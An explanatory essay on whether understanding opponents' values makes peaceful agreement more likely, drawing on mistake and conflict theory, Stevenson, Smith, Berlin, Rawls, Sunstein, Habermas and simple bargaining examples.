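# Does understanding other people's values make peaceful agreement more likely?

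## The question and the terms it needs

People who want different things have to live alongside each other, and their disputes range from where two friends should eat to who should govern a country. Philosophers, economists, political scientists and psychologists have studied how such disputes end. Much of this research concerns what happens when opponents come to understand each other's values. Some expect the dispute to shrink, because they think much of it came from error about the facts or the other side, and because people who know what their opponents want can look for arrangements that suit both. Others expect the parties to discover that their aims are incompatible, and think they may fight harder as a result.

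The answer matters to mediators, diplomats and organisers of dialogue groups because much of their work assumes that understanding helps. The question is harder than it looks, partly because "understanding" can mean several different states of mind, and because peace and agreement can occur separately.

### Mistake theory and conflict theory

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) named the two expectations in *Conflict Vs. Mistake*. He took the distinction from a commenter on his blog. EA Forum's *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory* relates it to an older contrast in sociology between conflict theory and structural functionalism (roughly, the study of society as a system whose parts keep it going).

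In Alexander's sketch, mistake theorists treat politics as medicine. Doctors may argue about a diagnosis, but they all want the patient to recover, so evidence and open debate ought to bring them together eventually. Conflict theorists treat politics as war between blocs with different interests, and expect little from debate. An employee can "debate" a pay rise with the boss, but both know they are on opposite sides and the result will depend mostly on how much power each has.

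Alexander meant these as caricatures, and each has a weak version that is easy to refute, in which stupid people make simple errors or wicked people want wicked things. In the strong version of conflict theory, neither side has to be wicked. For example, some people want to lift the poor out of poverty by spreading modern industrial civilisation, and others want to preserve traditional cultures, flaws included. Each side can fully understand the other's reasoning, but no policy gives both what they want.

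The best source for the strong version of mistake theory is a comment by a reader, John Schilling, which Alexander reprinted in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018). Schilling grants that people pursue selfish interests at one another's expense. But he claims that in almost all real conflicts a negotiated deal would still be best for everyone, and that the facts, including the balance of power, narrow down which deals are plausible. In his view, escalating when such a deal is available is usually a mistake. He gives no count of real conflicts to support "almost all", so his claim is a conjecture, but it is the right one to test. The strong versions of mistake theory and conflict theory both accept that aims clash. They disagree about whether there is usually a settlement that each side prefers to fighting, and whether ignorance is what keeps the parties from reaching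 it.

In 2018, Alexander thought conflict theory was probably the less helpful view in general, but he allowed that both views were true in parts and said he was less sure than before. He had classed "principal-agent problems" (officials or managers whose aims differ from those of the people they serve) under mistake theory, and he accepted readers' objection that these are clearly conflicts of aims. He ended by suggesting that each camp treats as noise what the other treats as the essence of politics. Ngo (2018), in *In defence of conflict theory*, rejected even Alexander's tentative preference for mistake theory. As EA Forum summarises the argument, for most of history the large gains came from overruling people who benefited from the status quo, and the demand to tax the rich is arguably why progressive taxation exists at all.

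Alexander returned to the subject with a firmer view and a narrower target in *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist* (2025), which defines conflict theory as the belief that political disagreements come from material conflict. On this view, the rich support capitalism because it benefits them, and nobody is confused. Alexander objects with a free-rider argument. Someone who earns $1 million a year might save $50,000 from a tax cut, but if a million others already campaign for it, one more makes no difference, and if nobody does, one campaigner achieves nothing. If people were purely selfish, therefore, almost no one would campaign.

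Alexander adds two American cases. In 2017 the Trump administration capped the deduction of state and local taxes from federal tax, which by his estimate cost well-paid professionals in high-tax states about 5% of their salary. Those professionals had great influence in the Democratic party, yet the party left the cap in place through four years in office, and nobody marched against it. People feel far more strongly about vaccines, though no parent on either side gains anything by being wrong about them. His explanation is that people hold the political positions that make them feel good about themselves and that humiliate whoever has humiliated them.

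The vaccine case is good evidence that a fierce quarrel can rest on somebody's error. But the post is a weak argument against the strong version of conflict theory, because it deals only with material interests. It does not address clashes over how people ought to live or over status, though Alexander himself describes a clash over status when he says that rich and poor are each trying to award themselves the same trophy. His remedy is to honour the rich as job creators in exchange for a little more of their money. This is in effect a trade across issues, in which each side gives up what matters less to it for what matters more. It would work only if the poor cared less about the honour than about the money, and by his own account many of them do not.

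### A dispute about dinner

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) used smaller quarrels as examples. In *Facts and Values* (1963), he describes two men who plan to dine together, one of whom wants a restaurant that the other dislikes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* retells another version, in which one diner (here called Tom) wants music and the other (Ruth) wants quiet.

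A value is something a person wants, or holds right, for its own sake, as Ruth wants quiet. A belief, such as that the trattoria on the square is quiet on Tuesdays, can be false. Ruth's world model is all her beliefs about how things are and what each action would lead to. She and Tom have a shared world model if they accept the same beliefs about the restaurants, the prices, the consequences and what each of them wants. Even with a shared world model, they can want different dinners.

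Stevenson distinguishes disagreement in belief, where two beliefs cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where two attitudes cannot both be satisfied. He counts any disposition for or against something as an attitude, so the term covers more than values. For example, Tom may be against the trattoria only because he thinks it is expensive.

The same quarrel can therefore have different causes. Suppose Tom also likes quiet, and proposes the jazz club because he thinks the band has Tuesdays off, while Ruth thinks it plays. They disagree about a fact, and a phone call would settle it. Now suppose they both know the band plays, and Tom wants to go for that reason. A call would not help, because they want different things. Stevenson gives a purer example of this second kind of disagreement. A mother does not want her son to play football because it is dangerous, and the son agrees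 about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

Most disputes mix disagreement in attitude with disagreement in belief. In Stevenson's main example, a union and a company disagree in attitude because the union wants higher wages and the company does not. They also disagree in belief about how much the cost of living has risen and how much the company can afford. Their attitudes determine which facts are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union can agree but call the fact irrelevant, because it won't change anyone's mind about wages now.

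We can say more about what Ruth and Tom could agree on if we use some invented numbers. A utility function assigns each outcome, including risky ones, a number that represents how strongly a person prefers it.

| Outcome | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet trattoria | 100 | 45 |
| Garden café with a little music | 75 | 70 |
| Jazz club | 10 | 100 |
| Hotel dining room | 50 | 40 |
| Each eats at home | 30 | 30 |
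| They quarrel until the kitchens close | 0 | 0 |

Each person's best evening is scored 100 and their worst 0. Ruth's 75 for the café means that she would be just as happy with the café for certain as with a gamble that gave her a 75% chance of the trattoria and a 25% chance of the quarrel. The numbers can't be compared between people, so the table doesn't show whether Ruth would enjoy the café more than Tom would.

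If they cannot agree, each eats at home. This is their fallback, the outcome each party gets without an agreement, which economists call the disagreement point. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that both prefer to the fallback. Of the restaurants, it includes the trattoria, the café and the hotel, but not the jazz club, because Ruth would rather be at home. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) applies the idea to parties who might jointly own an AI system, but who may acquire rival systems instead if they find the joint terms unattractive.

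An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. The hotel fails this test, since both Ruth and Tom would do better at the café. The trattoria and the café pass. The jazz club also passes, because any move away from it would make Tom worse off. But Ruth would not accept the jazz club, so Pareto-optimality alone is a poor test of whether people will accept an outcome.

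People can agree on a procedure while they still disagree about which outcome is better. A coin toss between the trattoria and the jazz club is worth 55 to Ruth and 72.5 to Tom. Both would take it over going home, although Ruth would want to back out if she lost. Stevenson makes a similar point about the union and the company, which may agree to arbitration because each prefers even an unfavourable ruling to a continued impasse.

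The range can also be empty. If each of them valued a night at home at 80, no restaurant on the list, and no lottery between the restaurants, would be acceptable to both. If they were completely candid with each other, they would only find this out sooner.

The table also shows more than real opponents usually know. Ruth knows her own column but has to guess at Tom's, so his numbers are his private information. Under complete information, each would know both columns and know that the other knew them. Some refusals are also hard to represent in any such table. If Ruth is a vegetarian on principle and would not eat at a steakhouse for any sum of money, she has a protected value, which is a value that its holder refuses to trade for material goods.

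Nisan objects to Alexander's contrast in *conflict vs mistake in non zero sum games*, suggesting that people may talk like mistake theorists or conflict theorists because of their bargaining position, whatever they believe about the world. Nisan, who disclaims any expertise in game theory, separates the surplus (how close an outcome comes to being Pareto-optimal) from the allocation (whom it favours). For example, when two people are planning to go out, the one who expects to win the argument over where to go once they are in town benefits from putting the surplus first, by saying "Let's agree to go out, and choose a place later." The one who expects to lose that argument benefits from settling the allocation first, by saying "I'm not putting my coat on until we've chosen."

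The discussion under the post includes a political example. In March 2020 San Francisco voters tied the amount of new office space to the amount of new affordable housing, which let supporters of affordable housing secure their share before anyone built. A critic answered that fees from office construction pay for much of that housing, so there would be less of both. Another commenter thought that such disputes still came mostly from beliefs, because people who think there is little left to gain jointly will naturally care most about shares. That seems right but incomplete. Nisan's point is still a reason for caution about evidence, since a party that says a dispute is all a misunderstanding may simply be the one that would do well if everyone stopped arguing.

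### What "understanding" can mean

When people say that Tom understands Ruth, they may mean that he can predict her. He knows that she wants quiet and roughly how much she would give up to get it. He learns this by working out what she thinks and wants, which psychologists call perspective-taking. People may instead mean that Tom has empathy and feels what Ruth feels when the saxophone starts. Or they may mean that he now shares her view and wants a quiet evening himself.

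A good poker player predicts opponents without feeling for them. A parent can feel a child's misery over a refused sweet and still refuse it. Prediction can also make a settlement worse for the person being predicted. Once Tom knows that an evening at home is worth only 30 to Ruth, he knows how little he has to offer her.

In Stevenson's distinction, a prediction about other people's attitudes is a belief. Two people can therefore disagree in belief about whether most voters will favour a new tax while sharing the same attitude to the tax themselves. Learning what an opponent values likewise changes one's world model, but one's own values may not change. They sometimes do, because attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child who comes to believe that a live coal burns, for example, stops wanting to touch it. Whether values will change in a given dispute is a psychological question, and Stevenson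 thought that people usually cannot tell at the outset. It is logically possible for two people to share every belief and still want opposite things.

Even prediction is harder than it sounds, because people's actions depend on both their wants and their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Stevenson's example of a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. An onlooker cannot tell from the move alone whether the expert thinks the move is strong or is being kind to the novice.

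### What counts as success

Agreement is the easiest result to record, because the parties either settle or do not, but it is a poor measure of how good the settlement is. Ruth and Tom might agree on the hotel because each falsely believes the other likes it, and both would have a worse evening than they would have had at the café. The quality of an agreement therefore needs a separate measure, which compares the agreement with each party's fallback and with the Pareto-optimal outcomes they missed.

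Avoiding violence is also separate from reaching agreement. If Ruth and Tom go home on good terms, they have neither agreed nor fought, and if home is worth 80 to each of them, nothing has gone wrong. Stevenson allows that people may leave a difference unresolved because they are timid, short of time, or think others can lead their own lives. *A Normative Theory of Disagreement* defines disagreement so that different attitudes count only when the parties share a project that gives at least one of them reason to change. On this definition, two strangers who like different food do not disagree. In *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake*, Alexander's examples of ways to avoid conflict reduce what people have to decide together. Under freedom of religion, nobody has to settle which faith is right, and under federalism, each side governs its own area in its own way.

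People can also reach an agreement without real peace. A shopkeeper who pays for protection has reached an agreement and prefers it to the fallback, because the other party will break a window if the shopkeeper doesn't pay. Acceptance by everyone is therefore a weaker test than it sounds when one side can make refusal painful.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. Philosophical argument can show whether full understanding would necessarily make people's values converge, but not how often it does. Bargaining theory and the theory of shared beliefs show what follows from exact assumptions about what people know and want. Laboratory experiments can change what people know while holding everything else fixed, but they usually involve strangers and small sums. Surveys and field experiments reach real opponents, but tend to measure what they feel and say rather than what they agree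 to. Records of real negotiations have the stakes that experiments lack, but no control group. Procedures that build one model of everyone's preferences come closest to testing a shared world model directly, but only on the questions their organisers choose.

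## Philosophical arguments: would full understanding bring values together, and does agreement need it to?

Stevenson held that two people could share every belief and still want opposite things. Even if that is logically possible, people who knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well about them might in fact all come to want the same things. If they would, every lasting quarrel must rest on a mistake, and there is a good argument for hoping that understanding will bring peace. If they would still want different things, peace has to come from agreements between people with different values, and it matters whether they need to share reasons for agreeing.

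### The case for convergence

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith claimed that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires. Otherwise, he argued, nobody would have any normative reasons, meaning considerations that justify acting one way rather than another. As Sobel explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), a fully rational person in Smith's sense has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options vividly, working out the means to one's ends and making one's desires fit together. None of these conditions specifies what the person must end up wanting, so Smith's claim is not true by definition and could be false.

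Smith accounts for differences in taste, an apparent counterexample to convergence, by treating a preference as part of a person's circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, and no fact would change that, but he and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the wine bar. Convergence of this kind would not end conflict even if it occurred. Ruth and Tom, the diners of the previous section, could agree completely that lovers of quiet have a reason to choose the trattoria and lovers of music the jazz club, and still want to spend the evening in different places. In Sobel's example, two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves have desires with the same content in the sense Smith needs, but only one of them can have the slice.

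Sobel doubts that values would converge. He borrows a distinction between tastes and ideals from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. His wish not to be cruel is an ideal, because he wants to avoid cruelty even if he someday comes to want to be cruel. People also have ideals they don't consider moral. Someone may want to dress fashionably even on days when they don't feel like it, without thinking that anyone else must. For Smith to be right, rational people would have to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and then about the ideals themselves, and it is hard to see which facts would lead them to agree.

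Smith's positive evidence was that moral argument has helped to settle entrenched disputes before, so he thought it reasonable to expect it to settle present ones. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this the Historical Thesis. Sobel replies that much past agreement owed a lot to force, guile, religious authority and bad logic, or arose among people who already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. Smith needs cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and sound argument, but the agreement he cites arose within one extended community. His condition also requires unanimity, so one exception would defeat the claim. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* presses this point with Gilbert Harman's "successful criminal", a clear-headed man who sees no reason to spare his victims.

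Thirty years later, Smith (2024) conceded much of this in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, calling his attempt to show that rational people would converge a failure. He explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are both excellent reasoners. Each studies the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them and adjusts his own views until they fit together. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing in the world as possible, and Shcanlon ends up with a theory about what people owe each other. To show that one of them reasoned badly, an observer must say whose premises deserved belief. The obvious test, whether the premises lead to the moral truth, is circular because the convergence of good reasoners was supposed to establish what that truth is.

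Smith now defends a smaller convergence. He defines an agent as anything that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires, which it can do better or worse. An ideal agent would reliably do what it has most reason to do, whatever its circumstances. Other people can make it less reliable by interfering, and so can its own later self if its desires change. Ideal agents would be more reliable if they all wanted everyone to have the capacities that agency requires and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Smith concludes that every ideal agent has these two desires, whatever else it wants.

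If he is right, this bears more on peace than on agreement, since rational opponents would want to leave each other alone while keeping their separate aims. It would not settle where Ruth and Tom should eat. The argument is also incomplete, because Smith shows only that his picture of the ideal agent does better than one rival, associated with Hume, and leaves for later the argument that it is the best available. A despot who expects nobody to interfere with him may fairly ask why he should care about being reliable in circumstances he will never face. Smith's ideal agents also live among other ideal agents, unlike anyone in a real dispute.

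### Disagreements that survive shared facts

Instead of arguing about ideal reasoners, philosophers can look for actual moral disagreements that mistakes do not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for. A given disagreement might not be radical for several reasons. People who differ over the death penalty may hold different beliefs about its effects. Self-interest may make one side resist a view that condemns its own conduct, or the parties may have thought too little about the question.

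The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral difference that these explanations could not account for. Existing anthropological reports seldom recorded whether a moral difference came from a difference in factual belief, so he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American southwest, published in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* retells his main example. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them on a string as pets. The play was rough and the birds seldom lived long, but one informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt asked whether the Hopi thought that birds feel no pain, or that animals are rewarded after death for their suffering, and found that they believed neither. Since he found no belief that would explain the difference, he concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a basic difference of attitude.

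Michele Moody-Adams (1997) objects that a study like this can never rule out differing beliefs. Actions and words take their meaning from their cultural setting, so an outsider cannot be sure that a Hopi parent and a white visitor who watch the same child with the same bird are judging the same thing. The parent may see something in the play that the visitor has no word for and so never asks about. John Doris and his co-authors reply in *Moral Psychology* that if this difficulty could not be overcome, it would hurt both sides equally, because nobody could use observation to show that moral disagreements rest on factual ones either.

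The reply is fair, but it does not make Brandt's own case conclusive. He ruled out the explanations he could think of, but he may have missed a belief that explains the difference. His result makes a basic difference of attitude the most likely of the explanations he considered, but it is far from proving it.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) tried to strengthen the argument with a case from the United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had studied why white men in the American South are more likely than those elsewhere to kill during an argument, but no more likely to kill during a robbery. They explain the difference by a "culture of honour", in which a man must answer an insult or lose his standing. They trace this culture to herders who settled there from remote parts of Britain. Herds are far easier to steal than land, and where the state was weak, a reputation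 for violence deterred thieves.

Nisbett and his colleagues wrote to hundreds of American employers as a hardworking 27-year-old job applicant with one conviction. In some letters, the applicant had stolen a car when his family needed money. In others, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were clearly more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but the two groups did not differ in their sympathy for the thief. In a laboratory study at the University of Michigan, the experimenters had an accomplice bump into some white male students in a corridor and call them an "asshole". Cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by about 85% in the insulted southerners and 35% in the insulted northerners, compared with about 40% in students from either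 region who were not insulted. Testosterone rose by about 14% in the insulted southerners and 5% in the insulted northerners.

Doris and his colleagues can find no fact that the two groups disagree about. Both groups know that the word is an insult and that the dead man provoked the fight. Self-interest does not explain the pattern well, because the southern employers excused a stranger. There is also no sign that southerners reason worse than northerners.

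However, they do not discuss factual beliefs about what happens to a man who lets an insult pass. A southerner may think he will soon suffer another, and a northerner may think nothing further will happen. Nisbett and Cohen's own account of herding requires the southerner's belief to have once been true. If some southerners still hold it, part of the disagreement is about consequences. That is probably not all of it, because southerners were also more likely to tell survey interviewers that a man who failed to respond violently was "not much of a man", which sounds like a judgement of worth.

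Other critics accept the data but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser (2010) say that northerners and southerners both disapprove of violence after an insult and differ only in how strongly. They prefer a study of rural Mayan people in Chiapas, who judged causing harm by acting to be no worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. Mayans in a nearby town and Western internet users thought acting was much worse. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared eight traditional small-scale societies with two Western ones. Whether someone meant to do harm made a large difference to moral judgements in some of these societies, including both Western ones, and little or no difference in others.

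These studies show that people judge in different ways, but none of them brought the parties together with all the facts and time to think. *Moral Disagreement* calls confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical premature, partly because philosophers have not settled what counts as a shortcoming. Some, for instance, regard emotion as a distortion, while others regard it as a source of moral knowledge. The evidence still favours Brandt's view over Smith's 1994 view, because Smith's requires everyone to converge on everything, while Brandt's requires only that some differences last.

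### Berlin: understanding a value and still having to choose

*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* rejects Nisbett and Cohen's explanation of Southern honour as a way to deter thieves, and describes honour instead as a system that regulates competition for prestige. It also finds honour's principles morally plausible in some contexts, and suggests that this is evidence for pluralism, the view that several genuine values exist and can conflict.

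The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin gave pluralism its best-known statement in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) and later in "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988). He denied that all true values must fit together in one life or society. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak unprotected, and strict justice in a hard case rules out mercy. Berlin thought Machiavelli had seen this early. A person can understand and admire both Christian humility and the toughness and civic pride that made the Roman republic great, but nobody can live fully by both.

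Berlin held that a modern reader with enough imagination can understand why people in a distant culture lived as they did, and can recognise theirs as a way a human being could live. He used this to distinguish his view from relativism, which he compared to one person liking coffee and another champagne, with nothing more to say. Berlin thought people with different values have much more than that to discuss, but that they may still have to choose between those values after discussing them fully.

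This is a harder problem for mistake theorists than the Hopi birds, because the conflict arises within a single person as well as between groups. Suppose two legislators both care about liberty and equality and agree exactly on what a new tax would do to each. They have the same values and a shared world model, but one votes for the tax and the other against it because they weigh the two goods differently. Berlin adds that the goods may have no common measure. If so, a person may be unable to rank two outcomes even after long thought. No utility function describes such a person, because a utility function has to place every outcome above, below or level with every other.

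The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied to Berlin that such conflicts come from careless definitions. If liberty means the freedom to do whatever one likes, a law against murder reduces it. If it means the freedom to do as one likes while respecting other people's rights, the law takes away nothing of value. This may well work for murder, but in the tax case the two legislators will then disagree about how much of their income people have a right to, and so about what liberty is.

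Berlin hoped that pluralism would make people more tolerant. Since any settlement sacrifices something valuable, he recommended trade-offs and a "precarious equilibrium" that keeps societies out of desperate situations. His hope is reasonable, but pluralism does not guarantee tolerance. Someone can accept that an opponent's ideal is genuine, and that no common measure ranks it below their own, and still choose their own and fight for it.

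### Agreement that rests on usefulness

Almost everyone, whatever their religion or politics, favours health, wealth and the freedom to run their own life, so one might object that focusing on exotic cases understates how much people already agree. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run future, argues that this common ground is less solid than it looks. The essay is about whether people in a much richer world with very advanced AI would agree on what makes a future good.

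The main argument is that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant experience is good in itself, wants people to be healthy because illness is unpleasant. Someone who thinks the good life consists in getting what one wants also favours health, because sick people get less of what they want. Neither values health for its own sake, but they can work together while disease is common. Once people have as much health as they can use, the hedonist will start to favour lives of undifferentiated bliss with few wishes, which the other will consider poor or even bad.

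Forethought adds that people have reasons to conform, because unusual moral views cost them friends and trading partners and can invite coercion. The Mormon church, for example, endorsed polygamy until the American federal government put it under heavy pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The essay also says that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Their views have had little chance to diverge, so how similar they are now tells us little about whether people would agree after much more reflection. Superintelligent advisers could remove factual errors but might not bring values together, because each person might choose an adviser that starts from that person's own convictions, as politicians now choose advisers who share theirs.

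The image of the walkers assumes that nothing pulls them together, which is the claim most in need of proof. Suppose two people start from the same view and take steps of equal length in random directions. After *n* steps the typical distance between them (the root mean square) is √(2*n*) step lengths, which is about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000, and it grows without limit. Even a weak pull would keep them close. Suppose that before every step each of them goes back a tenth of the way towards some common point, because the arguments for the view at that point are slightly stronger. The typical distance between them then never exceeds about 3.2 step lengths, however long they walk.

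Forethought considers whether such a pull exists. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, good arguments might draw people towards them, though most people could find those truths so alien that they would decline to act on them. If there are none, reflection involves too many open choices for everyone to reach the same values. Even two utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. This seems right as far as it goes, but the argument about usefulness then depends on an unsettled question in moral theory, the same one on which Smith's argument failed.

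Another weakness of the claim that agreement will fade once it stops being useful is that people often come to value for its own sake what they first valued as a means. On Nisbett and Cohen's account, a code of honour helped southerners protect their herds, and they kept it long after most of the herds had gone. Similarly, Mormons came to believe in a rule that their church had adopted under pressure. Agreement about freedom might outlast its usefulness in the same way.

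Present disputes also take place in a world where people still have uses for more health and money. The essay sets a much higher standard than a peace settlement has to meet, since neighbours can live peacefully while disagreeing about the best possible world. It is about whether people would agree closely enough to reach a future nearly as good as possible, and it argues that only a narrow range of futures would qualify.

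Forethought puts more hope in compromise between people whose values stay different than in convergence. It also points out that similar values can make compromise harder. In its example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but serve different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have similar values, but each wants the same resources for a purpose that is worthless to the other, so either would gain more from a bargain with Claudia. So even if understanding did bring people's values closer, agreement would not always become easier.

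### Agreeing without the same reasons

Three accounts of how people who keep different values can agree require different amounts of common ground. The account by John Rawls, the American political philosopher, requires the most. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he accepted that free people will always hold different religions and philosophies, so no state could unite its citizens behind one of them without force. According to the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), he concluded that a deep consensus on his theory of justice may be impossible but an "overlapping consensus" is possible. Citizens agree on principles for their common institutions, such as freedom of conscience, and each finds support for those principles in their own outlook. A believer may hold that forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist that people should run their own lives, but both accept freedom of conscience as morally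 right.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) observes that people who cannot agree on principles often agree on cases. He thinks this is more common than the kind of agreement that interested Rawls, in which people share an abstraction but differ over particulars. Sunstein calls his version an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a result and a modest explanation for it but leave the deeper grounds open. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because ecosystems need the species, or because an obscure plant may turn out to contain a medicine. Similarly, two judges can agree that the speed limit is 60 miles an hour and that Jones broke it without having any theory of punishment.

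Sunstein takes an illustration from Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court judge, who helped write the sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. People asked why the commission had relied on past practice instead of working out rationally what each crime deserves. Breyer answered that the commission could not do so, because good arguments pointed in opposite directions. He invited anyone who doubted this to rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and compare the list with their friends' lists.

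People can also agree on an abstraction without agreeing on how it applies to particular cases. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that abstract formulas such as equality under the law let divided societies write constitutions, and that agreement on particular practices then keeps daily life going. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights likewise agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from. The drawback is that somebody must later decide what the formulas mean. When creating regulatory agencies, American legislators have often required only that rules be "feasible" or "reasonable", leaving the dispute to officials who took no part in the original agreement.

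The British political theorist John Gray asks for the least agreement on values. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he adopts Berlin's pluralism and concludes that it is a mistake to search for principles everyone can share. He recommends a modus vivendi, an arrangement in which people with conflicting values and ways of life live together peacefully under common institutions. People may accept it because they are tired of fighting, profit from trade or follow a faith that requires patience. Gray rejects any truce that allows evils such as genocide and slavery, which he thinks are bad for human beings in every way of life. Within that limit, he expects different societies to settle on different terms.

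### Why digging can undo an agreement

Such agreements can weaken when the parties try to work out why they hold them. Suppose three legislators support the endangered species law, each for one of the three reasons above, and a colleague asks them to write its purpose into the text. They then have to say what the law should do in cases that had not come up.

| Species | Duty to nature | Stable ecosystems | Possible medicines |
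|---|---|---|---|
| Wild plant that feeds many insects and that chemists have barely studied | Protect | Protect | Protect |
| Cave beetle on which nothing else depends, and which chemists have studied without result | Protect | No need | No need |
| Rare moss that other species could replace, and that will grow in a laboratory | Protect in the wild | No need | Keep a laboratory sample |

The three committee members all want to save the plant, which is the case before them, but they disagree about the beetle and the moss. If they voted on their three reasons for saving the plant, each reason would get only one vote out of three. A committee that passed only laws whose purpose it had also approved would therefore reject a law that every member supports.

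Losing is also harder to accept at this level of abstraction. The legislator who cares about medicines can lose a vote about one beetle and carry on as before, but a law that declares duties to nature to be the only proper ground for protection implies that her own way of thinking is mistaken. Sunstein regards avoiding such declarations as a form of mutual respect, because it spares people an attack on their most basic commitments when the case does not require one. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he advises people who disagree about an abstraction to move to something more particular.

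The three legislators can fully understand one another's reasons and still pass the law. They run into trouble when they have to adopt one reason in common. A shared world model is therefore compatible with an incompletely theorized agreement, as long as nobody treats the differences it reveals as something the group must resolve.

Dworkin objected that judges cannot decide in advance how deep their reasoning should go. A modest principle that seems to settle a case may conflict with another principle the court has accepted, so the judge has to look for a more general one to decide between them. A bad practice can also survive because people who agree on a result don't have to discuss their reasons, and so may not notice that those reasons are ugly. Sunstein concedes that courts sometimes need high-level abstractions, and the respect he recommends for other people's abstractions does not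 extend to those that are invidious or plainly confused.

### Whether such settlements last

Rawls's own objection to a modus vivendi is that it lasts only as long as the balance of power does. His example is the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. Both sides believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, and each would have imposed its own if it had become strong enough. Suppose toleration is worth 60 to each side, victory 100 and defeat 0. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth 50 and both prefer peace. If one side's chance rises to 70%, war is worth 70 to it, and it attacks. An overlapping consensus is meant to change how much each side values these outcomes. A believer who thinks forced conversion is wrong no longer values a victory that would bring it about at 100, and may prefer toleration however strong their church becomes.

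The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought even this was too little. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) he distinguished compromise, which each party may accept for its own reasons, from consensus reached through argument, which has to rest on reasons that convince everyone in the same way. In an exchange with Rawls in 1995 he objected that when citizens each check a principle against their private outlook and happen to approve, they only discover that their views coincide. They have not convinced one another, and nobody has judged the principle from a standpoint they all share. If one group's outlook changes, it may withdraw its support, and the others will have no argument to offer that the group has ever accepted.

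The worry has some historical support. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let each prince in the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism. It left out the Calvinists, and the two sides never agreed on what should happen to church lands when a bishop converted. Disputes over both contributed to the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618. But by then the settlement had prevented a general religious war in Germany for six decades, even though each side thought the other damned. The two sides also fought despite sharing the same scriptures and most of a creed.

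Common reasons are therefore neither necessary for peace nor enough to secure it. They matter most when one side could gain by breaking the agreement, or when a new case arises that it does not cover. A rule about which side of the road to drive on needs no shared philosophy, because nobody gains by breaking it. Rawls also accepted that a modus vivendi can become an agreement on principle. People who first accept toleration because they cannot win may find that it works, raise children under it and come to think it right.

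Habermas also considers bargained compromise legitimate when interests cannot be reconciled, provided that the procedure gives each party a fair chance to influence the result. His demand for common reasons then applies to the procedure. Agreeing on a procedure is easier than agreeing on the good life, though the stronger party will often have its own view of what is fair.

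## What bargaining theory says when values are known and when they are hidden

Bargaining theory assumes that the parties are no longer trying to convince each other. It takes as given each party's utility function and fallback (what they get without an agreement), and works out which agreements both would prefer to their fallbacks and whether they will reach one. An economist can solve the same problem with the values known and then with them hidden, and compare the results to see what understanding adds and who benefits.

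### Two issues and three pairs of values

Suppose A and B have to divide some farmland and a river's water, and can split each in any proportion. A values all the land at 80 points and all the water at 20, while B values the land at 20 and the water at 80. If they fail to agree, each gets 45 points.

The obvious settlement splits the land and water evenly and gives each of them 50. If they know each other's weights, they can trade so that A takes all the land and B all the water, which gives each of them 80 without either changing their values.

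Suppose instead that land and water are worth 50 each to both of them. Their payoffs then sum to 100 under any division, so whatever A gains, B loses. They can still agree on any division that gives each at least 45, but understanding each other better can't help them find one that both prefer to an equal split. The same is true if both value the land at 80 and the water at 20, because the gain in the original case came from the difference in their values.

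A difference in values can also rule out a deal. In a variant of the opposed-weights example, A holds the river sacred and loses up to 100 points, in proportion to B's share of the water. The fallback is still 45 points each.

| Values | Split both equally (A, B) | A takes the land, B the water (A, B) | Does any division beat both fallbacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed weights | 50, 50 | 80, 80 | Yes |
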